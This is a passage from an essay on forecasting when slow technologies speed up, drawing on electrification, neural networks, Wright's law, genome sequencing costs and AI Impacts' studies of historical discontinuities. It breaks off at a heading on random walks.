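David and Wright find the same break in total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. It grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. But the share of power from electric motors rose fairly evenly, by about 2.3 percentage points a year before 1919 and 2.8 afterwards, so a forecaster who tracked that share would have missed the takeoff in productivity.

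The difference lay in how factories used the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Large plants often gained nothing from the change, because a big steam engine was still cheaper to run.

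Engineers then divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could have one storey and lighter walls, and its owner could arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. Work moved faster, and the owner could now alter one department without shutting down the rest. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes the energy savings as slight and attributes most of the benefit to better factory organisation.

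The missing complement was a new kind of factory, and owners had little reason to build one while the old one still worked. David and Wright consider this the main reason factories were slow to adopt electric motors. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as large power stations replaced generators in individual plants, and companies invested heavily in new buildings in the 1920s.

Changes in the labour market may explain part of the surge. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier. If employers had only replaced expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital should have fallen. Instead it rose, especially in industries that electrified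 more. David and Wright conclude that electrification and the labour market both mattered. These correlations fit that conclusion but cannot cleanly separate the two effects.

Studies of individual places and plants suggest that the long delay in gains from electricity came mostly from slow adoption, and that plants that did adopt it benefited quickly. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) found in *Powering Up Productivity* that the gains in labour productivity from electricity were "rapid and long-lasting". In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) compared manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that those who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not.

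But quick gains alone cannot explain the timing of the national surge. Suppose electrifying a plant immediately raised its productivity by 30 percent, a number invented for illustration. If the electrified share of industry followed electricity's share of power, this would have added about 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth before 1919 and 0.8 in the 1920s. The jump in growth of more than four points must have had another cause, such as larger gains from the new factory layouts or the changes in the labour market.

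### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make this kind of delay look worse than it is. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) studied general purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which have uses throughout the economy. Firms have to redesign their processes, retrain staff and develop software to benefit from these technologies. Statisticians record the cost of this work but often miss the value of what it creates.

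In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers make 100 units a day. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning the production line, so daily output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10 percent. A year later the ten return to their old jobs, the new line makes everyone 15 percent more productive than before the redesign, and output rises to 115. Measured productivity jumps 28 percent from its low, so its path over time looks like the letter J. If statisticians had counted the redesign as output worth 10 units a day, they would have recorded no fall and attributed part of the later gain to that investment.

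Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity, with these hidden investments included, was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. In the later phase of the J-curve, the official figures should overstate growth and the gap should shrink. The gap was still widening in 2017, so these estimates support the early phase of the curve for computing, but the rebound was still a prediction.

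The J-curve doesn't explain everything that came before the surge of the 1920s. Output per unit of capital had been falling since at least 1879, before factories had electric motors. Forecasters could also use hidden investment to excuse any disappointing technology, because a firm that spends years on a useless reorganisation will show the same dip. The dip alone is therefore no reason to expect a recovery. Better evidence would come from firms that have already finished reorganising.

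### Neural networks before 2012

For decades, neural networks lacked two complements, computing power and data. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early one in the late 1950s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how to adjust each connection to reduce the network's errors. A few years later, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postal codes. Most researchers in computer vision nevertheless preferred other methods until 2012.

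In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The winning error rate had been 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011, and their network cut it to 15 percent.

They still used backpropagation and a design descended from LeCun's, but they had improved the design and the training, and they worked at a far larger scale. Their network had about 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with 60,000 in one LeCun published in 1998. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips designed for video games.

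More money for neural networks in the 1990s would probably not have produced either missing complement, graphics chips or labelled photographs, much sooner. Gamers paid for the development of the chips, and internet users supplied the photographs. The labels, however, were a deliberate investment by Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, who organised the labelling and released ImageNet in 2009.

The training run took about six days. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the same run would have taken about 17 years on the machines of 1997 and three months on those of 2006. This estimate is rough, because graphics chips were an unusually large step for this kind of work, but it suggests that a determined group could have managed one run a few years earlier. But finding a design that works takes many runs, and nobody yet had the labelled photographs.

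### When it pays to wait

Nobody should have started a 17-year training run in 1997, because a faster computer bought later would have overtaken it. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out how long to wait before starting such a computation in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They were astronomers at the University of Arizona and, according to a footnote, wrote the paper in two days, but the mathematics is sound.

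Suppose a job would take W years on today's computer, and the speed available for a given price doubles every 1.5 years. Someone who waits t years, buys a computer and then runs the job finishes after

T = t + W × 2^(−t/1.5)

years. Each extra year of waiting adds one year to the first term and shortens the second. To find the earliest finish, set the derivative to zero:

1 − W × (ln 2 / 1.5) × 2^(−t/1.5) = 0

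This holds when the running time, W × 2^(−t/1.5), has fallen to 1.5 / ln 2, or 2.16 years. The best wait is therefore

t = 2.16 × ln(W / 2.16)

and the job finishes 2.16 years after that. If W is below 2.16 years, or 26 months, the formula gives a negative wait, so the buyer should start at once.

| Time needed on today's computer | Best wait | Finished after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | none | 2.0 years |
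| 5 years | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 100 years | 8.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10,000 years | 18.3 years | 20.4 years |

Waiting saves little time on shorter jobs. For a job of about 41 months, the best wait is a year, which brings the finish forward by just over three months.

The calculation assumes that the buyer uses the same computer until the job is done. Someone who can always rent the latest machine never gains by waiting. That person would finish the ten-year job in 3.7 years by starting immediately, and would finish less than three months later by taking the first year off. The early work still helps in this case, but only a little. As an example of how quickly hardware dates, *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on the vibrations of stars that repeats the 26-month rule, reports that processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since its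 author finished building a specialised computer.

A buyer who waits is also betting that the trend will last. *Simulations* (2012), an article on the pitfalls of computer simulation, does a similar calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Zhang (2022) argues in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* that growth in computing power is already gradually slowing. If speed doubles only every three years, a buyer who waits 3.3 years to start the ten-year job finishes after 8.0 years in total. If computers stop improving, the same buyer finishes after 13.3 years instead of ten.

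The most important assumption is that computers improve whether or not the buyer spends anything. If half of the improvement depended on the buyer's own work, speed would double only every three years while the buyer waited, and waiting would save time only on jobs longer than 4.3 years. If all of the improvement did, every year of waiting would delay the finish by a year. An astronomer can ignore this, because one purchase doesn't noticeably affect the chip industry. But chip makers pay for the next generation partly from sales of the current one, so if all their customers waited, progress would slow.

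### Wright's law and solar subsidies

According to Wright's law, the cost of one unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In a formula,

C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

where x is the total number of units made so far and C(1) is the cost of the first. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, and after ten doublings it is about 11 percent of its original level.

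If production causes the fall in cost, somebody has to buy the expensive early units, and waiting only delays the cheap ones. Production can reduce cost because manufacturers learn from making a product, larger factories make each unit more cheaply, and sales pay for research. But a straight line on a chart of cost against production cannot show whether production lowers cost or lower cost increases production.

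In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested forecasts for 51 products and technologies. They found that Wright's law performed about as well as a simple exponential trend in cost over time, even though they tested Wright's law using actual later production figures, which a forecaster would not have had.

Wright's law and the time trend give similar forecasts because the cumulative production of most technologies grows exponentially. If it doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 11 percent a year, and a line fitted to time predicts the same fall. The forecasts differ only when production growth changes. If a subsidy makes cumulative production double every year, Wright's law predicts that after ten years the cost will be 11 percent of its starting level, while the time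 trend predicts 33 percent. The similar accuracy of the two methods is therefore weak evidence against a causal effect of production on cost, because the data rarely include the change in growth that would reveal one.

Reverse causation is a stronger objection. Suppose research in universities lowers the price of a product by 10 percent a year, and each such cut raises annual sales by 37 percent. Cumulative production will soon double about every 2.2 years, and the price will fall by about 21 percent per doubling. The product will follow Wright's law closely even though production has no effect on its price. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it out of their model. They also cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved significantly before much production.

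Solar power subsidies are a better test, because they created demand before prices were low. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. A German law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power at a fixed price for 20 years, initially about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Panels were still too expensive for low prices to explain why many were installed in Germany. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built bigger factories to meet the demand, and prices eventually fell steeply.

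This makes it likely that production caused part of the fall in cost. It doesn't show how large that part was, because panels trade on a world market, which leaves no market unaffected by subsidies for comparison. For several years before 2008, a shortage of purified silicon kept panel prices high even as production grew quickly, so a forecaster relying on Wright's law would have expected cheaper panels too soon.

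A single country could have saved money by letting others buy the expensive early solar panels, but if every country had waited, that would have delayed the growth in solar power, at least to the extent that Wright's law is causal.

### Grants for new sequencing methods

*The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* reports that, after the Human Genome Project, NHGRI staff also expected "experience curve effects" to make later genomes cheaper than the first. But the drop in sequencing costs was mostly a cause of higher output rather than a result of it. Between 2007 and 2011, the cost per base at NHGRI's centres roughly halved with each doubling of their output, while their budget hardly changed. New machines had brought the cost down, and with a fixed budget, halving the cost per base doubles the output.

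In *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, Schloss, who managed such grants at NHGRI, distinguishes improving existing methods from searching for new ones. The large sequencing centres improved existing methods by automating steps, refining chemical recipes and telling manufacturers what was wrong with their machines. Richard Myers, who worked on the project, recalled visiting a Motorola phone factory with others to learn how to check quality at every step of an assembly line. He also said that developing technology in a working production line was hard because any change could disrupt the output.

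A centre that had to report its output several times a year had little reason to spend years on a method that might fail. NHGRI therefore gave separate grants to outsiders, including physicists and engineers. In 1995 it funded David Deamer and Daniel Branton to pursue a 1989 idea for reading DNA as it passes through a tiny hole, or nanopore. They published a proof of principle in 1996, but by Schloss's account the first commercial machine did not arrive until 2015. Oxford Nanopore, which sold it, had no direct NHGRI funding but licensed technology from several NHGRI grantees.

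The results of a research grant could be hard to foresee. Edward Cox at Princeton received a grant in 1991 to sequence DNA with an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip. He and his colleagues became interested in how DNA stretches, and one of their students founded a company that began selling a device for mapping very long DNA molecules in 2013. Stephen Quake's 1997 grant for reading single molecules led to a commercial machine in 2008.

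In 2004 NHGRI began a ten-year programme to cut sequencing costs a hundredfold in five years and another hundredfold in the next five. It met the first goal, as the cost of a genome fell 132-fold, from $20.4 million in April 2004 to about $155,000 in April 2009. At the average pace from 2001 to 2004, the cost would have fallen only about 20-fold. The people who set the goal had studied possible new methods, and their target was closer to the result than a forecast from the earlier trend would have been. Over the next five years the cost fell 31-fold, well short of the second goal.

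Schloss writes that the programme helped fund versions of almost all the newer commercial sequencing technologies. This does not prove that the programme caused the drop in 2008. The first new machine was on sale in 2005, a year after the programme began, and Solexa's founders had started work in the late 1990s. The grants may have helped companies improve their machines, and NHGRI's centres gave them large, experienced customers. The case that the funding mattered is stronger for later methods such as nanopores, which NHGRI supported for two decades before a product existed.

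These grants cost little compared with sequencing itself. NHGRI's *Extramural Research News Features* reports that the institute awarded about $6.7 million in a later round, roughly a tenth of what its sequencing centres received each year in the mid-2010s. Such grants could pay for themselves if they made a much cheaper method available even a few months sooner.

### Which early spending could have waited

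Early spending on a technology could have waited if the technology would have improved without it. Large-scale human sequencing clearly could have waited in 1990, and the Human Genome Project's planners did postpone it. In her memoir *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project*, Elke Jordan, one of the project's first managers, recalls that two expert reports in 1988 had advised starting with smaller genomes and better technology. That groundwork could not have waited, because it gave the sequencing centres the skills and methods they used to speed up.

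The maps are a more mixed case. The public project needed them because it sequenced one mapped piece at a time. But Schloss notes that by 2002 the centres had moved away from mapping, and sequencing without maps was becoming the dominant approach. A project that started later might have needed fewer maps. It still could not have waited for the cheap machines of 2008, because they relied on the reference genome to order their short reads.

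Factory owners with working steam plants were usually right to wait, but the early buyers of motors may have helped those who followed. Devine explains that Edison's company encouraged factories to use motors because motors drew power during the day, when few people needed lamps. This daytime use spread the cost of the power stations over more hours and probably helped make electricity cheaper.

Researchers would have wasted money on enormous neural network training runs in the 1990s. But the inexpensive work on backpropagation and network design was worth doing early, because without it, the people who had fast graphics chips and labelled photographs in 2012 would still have had to invent a way to use them.

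Sponsors rarely know whether the fast phase will come, so they also need to consider what the groundwork is worth without it. Jordan recalls that people often compared the genome project with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. The genome project's supporters could argue that researchers would get useful maps, methods and smaller genomes at every stage, whereas the accelerator would produce no results until it was built.

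## How often a slow technology speeds up

A sponsor who wonders whether a slow technology will ever speed up would want a base rate, the share of slow technologies that eventually do. Sequencing, chess computers, solar power and factory motors can't provide one, because people chose these examples knowing that they had sped up.

The researchers who have looked for a base rate counted sudden jumps, which are easier to find in old data than gradual change. Many jumps come from the fourth mechanism, in which a faster method replaces the one in use, as next-generation machines replaced Sanger sequencing.

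Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method scores 100 and improves by 2 percent a year, while a new one scores 1 and improves by 30 percent a year. The old method holds the record for 19 years, and anyone who plots only the record sees growth of 2 percent a year. Then the new method overtakes it, and the record starts growing by 30 percent a year, without a sudden jump in its level.

The record jumps if something delays the use of the new method after it has become better than the old one. If the delay is five years, the record rises 3.4-fold on the day the new method is first used, an increase that would have taken the old method 61 years. Someone who had plotted the progress of both methods could have predicted the jump.

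### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated in 2020, is a broad search for discontinuities, single jumps worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Katja Grace and her colleagues collected inventions that might have caused one, partly by offering the public a bounty for suggestions. For each invention they chose measures with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day. They then calculated

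size of jump = (new record − last record) / earlier rate − years since last record

If a trend looked exponential, they compared logarithms instead. They called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. They also called a jump robust if Grace judged that it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Mercury, the first one found, had to be below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) when physicists discovered the effect in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 K, an average rise of 0.41 K a year. The next year a new ceramic superconducted at 93 K. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so the record was about 140 years ahead of the trend, which matches the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in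 the maximum superconducting temperature*.

The formula divides a jump by the earlier rate of progress, so a jump of a given size counts as more years when earlier progress was slow. AI Impacts estimates that the record rose by 5.7 K a year after 1987. If it had risen that fast before then, the 58 K jump would have counted as nine years of progress, too few for the list. Some of the association between slow starts and big jumps therefore comes from the formula itself.

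The 21 case studies cover 38 trends. Twenty of these trends contain at least one substantial discontinuity, and together they contain 88, of which 39 are large. But many of the discontinuities are unconvincing because the earlier trend was too noisy or too short. Only 20 are robust, and 14 are both large and robust. Those 14 come from ten events, because one invention can cause a jump in several trends.

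| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
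| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

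Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. That figure is too high for technology in general, because Grace and her colleagues looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound. Even in these trends, large, robust jumps were rare, averaging one per thousand years of trend.

Some of the sizes depend heavily on the curve the researchers fitted. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend on a linear or exponential curve. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a simpler case. The record for the longest suspension span grew by 3.8 metres a year from 1826 to 1929, and in 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat it by more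 than 500 metres, or about 130 years of growth at the earlier rate.

### Jumps and takeoffs

A technology can take off without a discontinuity if its progress is measured often, so a count of discontinuities can miss the takeoff. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about a thousandfold in four years, but no single figure in NHGRI's series was close to ten years ahead of the earlier trend. If NHGRI had published figures only for October 2007 and October 2011, the same fall would have been a single discontinuity of about 12 years.

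Land speed records are similar. AI Impacts found that they were rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year until jet-propelled cars arrived, and then by 164 miles per hour a year. Yet none of the new records was ten years ahead of the average pace since the first land speed record.

Changes in the rate of progress are closer to what people mean by a takeoff. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted a fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, with the printing press, which is not on the robust list, the number of books produced in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43. Grace warns that she made the count of rate changes quickly and that someone should check it. If the count holds up, a jump is a good reason to expect more fast progress, but this does not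 help a forecaster whose technology is still slow, because the jump has not happened yet.

### What caused the largest jumps

In six of the ten events, a new method replaced an old one. Telegraph cables replaced ships for carrying short messages, an aeroplane beat the liners, and a missile beat the aeroplanes. Nuclear weapons replaced chemical explosives, and ceramics replaced metals as the best superconductors. The other four were mainly much bigger or more powerful versions of things people already made.

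The aeroplane and the missile made large jumps because a barrier had held them back, as in the invented example above. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, a speed the fastest liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner.

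A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. It must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest aircraft that could carry a military payload across in 1945 flew at 288 knots. The first missile to make the crossing was therefore bound to break the speed record for carrying a military payload across by a wide margin. Grace argues that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

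Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee. According to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight in 1940, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Physicists had discovered a new source of energy only a few years earlier, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices to use it. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the size of the jump to the huge gap between the energy stored in atomic nuclei and in chemical bonds, rather than to the need for a critical mass of material, which looks like a threshold effect.

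The first nuclear weapons did not make explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920 using TNT, and $16,800 in 1946 using a nuclear bomb (both in 2014 dollars). Including development costs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The estimates are rough, and the TNT price excludes the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb.

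AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress might be smoother on the measures people care about most because many people look for improvements there and find plenty of small ones. The count of discontinuities fits this idea. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

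Several of the record holders were poor products. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and never filled its holds. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and the Germans used it to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been possible for years before anyone thought it worth building. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

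### Fast phases that ended

A fast phase can also stop abruptly. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians raised the record height for a structure from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, almost four thousand years later. By many measures, nobody built a bigger ship than the Great Eastern for forty years.

The highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct at ordinary pressure rose from 35 K in 1986 to about 133 K in 1993, or 14 K a year. A forecaster who extended that line would have expected a room-temperature superconductor by about 2004. Instead the record stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, before researchers raised it to about 150 K.

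That makes about 17 K in three decades, or roughly half a kelvin a year, hardly faster than before 1986. (Some materials superconduct at much higher temperatures under enormous pressure. AI Impacts' data include one of them, which is probably why its figure for the new rate lies between the two.) The cost of sequencing a genome similarly fell very fast for several years and then stalled.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

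In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list includes condoms, roller coasters and nuclear power, and its editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities. Sempere read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous.

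He decided that 19 of the 50 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of them big, a base rate of 24 percent. He guessed that a closer investigation would confirm about a third of the 12 as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards. That would leave four out of 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to 10 percent.

Someone from AI Impacts replied that Sempere had estimated what share of all technologies look promising to someone searching for jumps, while AI Impacts had started from promising cases and checked how many held up. AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. He had rated seven of those eight as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven. If the same fraction of his 12 big cases held up, the base rate would be 12/50 × 3/7, or about 10 percent.

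The two estimates agree, but neither is precise. Sempere pointed out that with only eight cases, two confirmations would be about as likely as three if the true rate were 32 percent. He also admitted that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. Another difficulty, raised in the reply, is that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies and so has more chances to show a jump. Sempere checked this in his own data and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of both the broad and the narrow fields.

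Sempere's judgements of what counts as big are debatable. He included the transistor because of the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible, although he conceded that it was worse than its rivals at first. The amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. But he thought AI Impacts was too strict because it had left the printing press off its robust list. He suspected that its standard excluded real jumps for which good data no longer exist.

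One commenter objected that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is almost useless, because with enough hindsight researchers can always find some quantity that rose smoothly, even if only a few specialists knew about it at the time. The commenter would rather ask whether a change came as a shock to the people it affected. Sempere answered that his list included such cases. Radar, for example, improved in several steps during the Second World War, but so quickly that German submarines became much less effective.

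Radar also had massive government funding. Another commenter wanted to separate jumps in technology from jumps in spending, which is useful because forecasters can often predict large spending.

Even if one technology in ten eventually makes a large jump, the chance in any one decade is much lower. Sempere calculated how long each big discontinuity took to arrive, leaving out printing and counting from the technology's beginning or from 1750, whichever came later. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years. Their average of 88 years implies a chance of roughly 1 percent per year. Multiplying by the 10 percent of technologies that ever have a large, robust jump gives 0.1 percent per year, or about 1 percent per decade. This assumes the chance is the same every year, which Sempere doubted. For AI, he raised the 10 percent to about 30 percent, on grounds he called unprincipled.

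Neither he nor AI Impacts asked whether the technologies had started slowly, so their figures show only how often technologies in general make a jump. The rate could be higher, lower or the same for technologies that start slowly.

### Technologies that stayed slow or slowed down

People who argue from slow starts rarely mention fusion power. Physicists measure progress towards a reactor with the triple product, which multiplies the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s the triple product rose roughly ten-thousandfold, doubling about every two and a quarter years. It then had to rise less than tenfold more for the reaction to sustain itself. Counting doublings, as Kurzweil recommends, would have led to a forecast of a self-sustaining reaction by about 2005.

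In 1997 JET, a European experiment in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. That ratio remained the record for machines of its type for more than 25 years. The next step required a much larger machine, ITER in France. In 2006 its sponsors planned to switch it on in 2016, and in 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034.

Laser fusion has recently done better. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules out, although the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant yet sells electricity. Fusion may still speed up, but its history weakens Kurzweil's best reply to his critics. Its measured performance kept doubling for decades, then fell behind that trend just short of the goal.

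Drug discovery became slower while its tools improved. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, chemists learned to make and test far more molecules, and sequencing became much cheaper. As with bacterial genomes, these gains did little to reduce the total cost, because they did not improve the most expensive step, finding out whether a drug helps people.

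The decline seems to have ended around 2010. American regulators approved 21 new drugs that year, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Spending also rose, so efficiency improved less than approvals did. In 2020 Scannell and other researchers concluded that the trend had broken, partly because of better information about the causes of disease. If they are right, cheap sequencing may have helped drug discovery after a long delay. But efficiency has so far regained only a small part of the 80-fold loss.

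Nuclear power grew quickly at first and then became more expensive. American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. Many reactors finished after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost several times as much. The two newest, at Vogtle in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion for about 2.2 million kilowatts. That is over $13,000 per kilowatt, although this figure includes interest and inflation since 2010.

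Reactors generally haven't followed Wright's law, which would have predicted lower costs as the industry gained experience. Safety rules changed while plants were under construction, and American utilities kept ordering different designs. South Korea, which repeated the same designs, did bring its costs down. Reactors are also so large that the industry gets little practice building them, whereas solar manufacturers make panels by the hundred million. The world has built fewer than 1,000 power reactors, so cumulative production has doubled about three times at most since the hundredth.

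The speed of passenger aircraft seemed to follow a clear exponential trend until 1958. The DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 200 miles per hour, and the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958 at nearly 600. If speeds had continued to triple every 22 years, airliners would now fly at about 18,000 miles per hour, slightly faster than the International Space Station.

Concorde carried passengers at about 1,350 miles per hour from 1976, but only 14 flew for airlines, and they retired in 2003. Today's long-distance airliners are slightly slower than the 707. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so going faster burns more fuel, and most passengers preferred cheaper tickets. Airlines instead kept improving fuel consumption and safety, and those improvements don't appear on a chart of speed.

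Military aircraft followed the same pattern two decades later. AI Impacts found that the airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before a British research aircraft broke it in 1956, and by 129 miles per hour a year afterwards. An American spy plane set the current record in 1976.

Nobody yet knows how brain mapping will turn out. Its supporters have compared it with the genome project. In his 2013 State of the Union address, President Obama said that every dollar spent on mapping the human genome had returned $140 to the economy, then mentioned the scientists mapping the human brain. Researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, that of a roundworm with 302 neurons, in 1986. The next big steps came in 2023, with the 3,016 neurons of a fruit fly larva, and in 2024, with the roughly 139,000 of an adult fly.

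On average, the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.3 years. At that pace, researchers would map a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, in the early 2060s, and a human brain, with 86 billion, in the early 2100s. But nearly all the growth came in the last two years of the period. It could be the start of an acceleration or a one-time jump made possible by one generation of microscopes and software.

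### How much a slow start tells a forecaster

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 technologies eventually take off. Nine of those 10 start slowly, and so do 80 of the other 90. The chance that a slow technology will take off is then 9/89, or 10.1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a technology picked at random. A forecaster learns almost nothing from a slow start in this example, because it is about as common among the failures (89 percent) as among the successes (90 percent).

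If only 40 of the 90 failures had started slowly, the chance that a slow technology speeds up would be higher, at 9/49, or 18 percent. Some technologies, such as nuclear power and supersonic travel, do start fast and then fail, but it seems unlikely that most failures follow that pattern. Many inventions never get far enough for anyone to write their history, so even Sempere's Wikipedia list probably leaves out most of them.

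Other evidence can raise the figure much more, provided it is common among successes and rare among failures. The table continues the invented example.

| What the forecaster knows | Technologies that take off | Technologies that do not | Chance of a takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| It started slowly | 9 | 80 | 10% |
| It started slowly, and a useful measure has doubled steadily for years | 6 | 8 | 43% |
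| Both of these, and a faster method already works on a small scale | 4 | 1 | 80% |

A measure that doubles steadily is useful only if it tracks the part of the job that limits the result. The number of molecules a chemist could test grew very quickly, but the number of successful drugs per dollar fell. The cost of the next doubling matters too. Sequencing laboratories could buy one new machine at a time, whereas fusion researchers needed one machine so large that its delays held up the whole field for decades.

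A working rival to the current method is stronger evidence that a technology will speed up if the rival has already been improving. Rockets were getting faster well before one could cross an ocean, and 454's sequencing machine was on sale more than two years before NHGRI's chart showed sequencing costs falling faster. If the technology still needs a complement that people already buy for other reasons, as gamers bought graphics chips, the forecaster also has less reason to fear that funding for the complement will run out.

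Knowing how much room for improvement is left helps forecasters. Physicists in 1940 could calculate that uranium held vastly more energy than TNT, which no one could have learned from a chart of earlier explosives. Aircraft engineers in 1958 knew that drag would make supersonic flight expensive. Theoretical limits are not always reliable, however. The theory that seemed to rule out superconductors above 30 K turned out not to apply to ceramic superconductors.

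These kinds of evidence often occur together, so a forecaster should not treat each as independent. A falling price attracts investment, which leads to both more doublings and more rival methods. The last row of the invented table counts only technologies with all three features, which avoids counting the same evidence twice. Filling the table with real numbers would require a list of technologies made in, say, 1980, notes on how each looked at the time, and a record of what happened to all of them afterward.

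## How well past data can date a takeoff

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts of the cost of 53 technologies. For each year in their data, they forecast later costs using only the yearly figures available by then, a method called hindcasting. Nobody has kept a similar record for takeoffs.

### A random walk with drift

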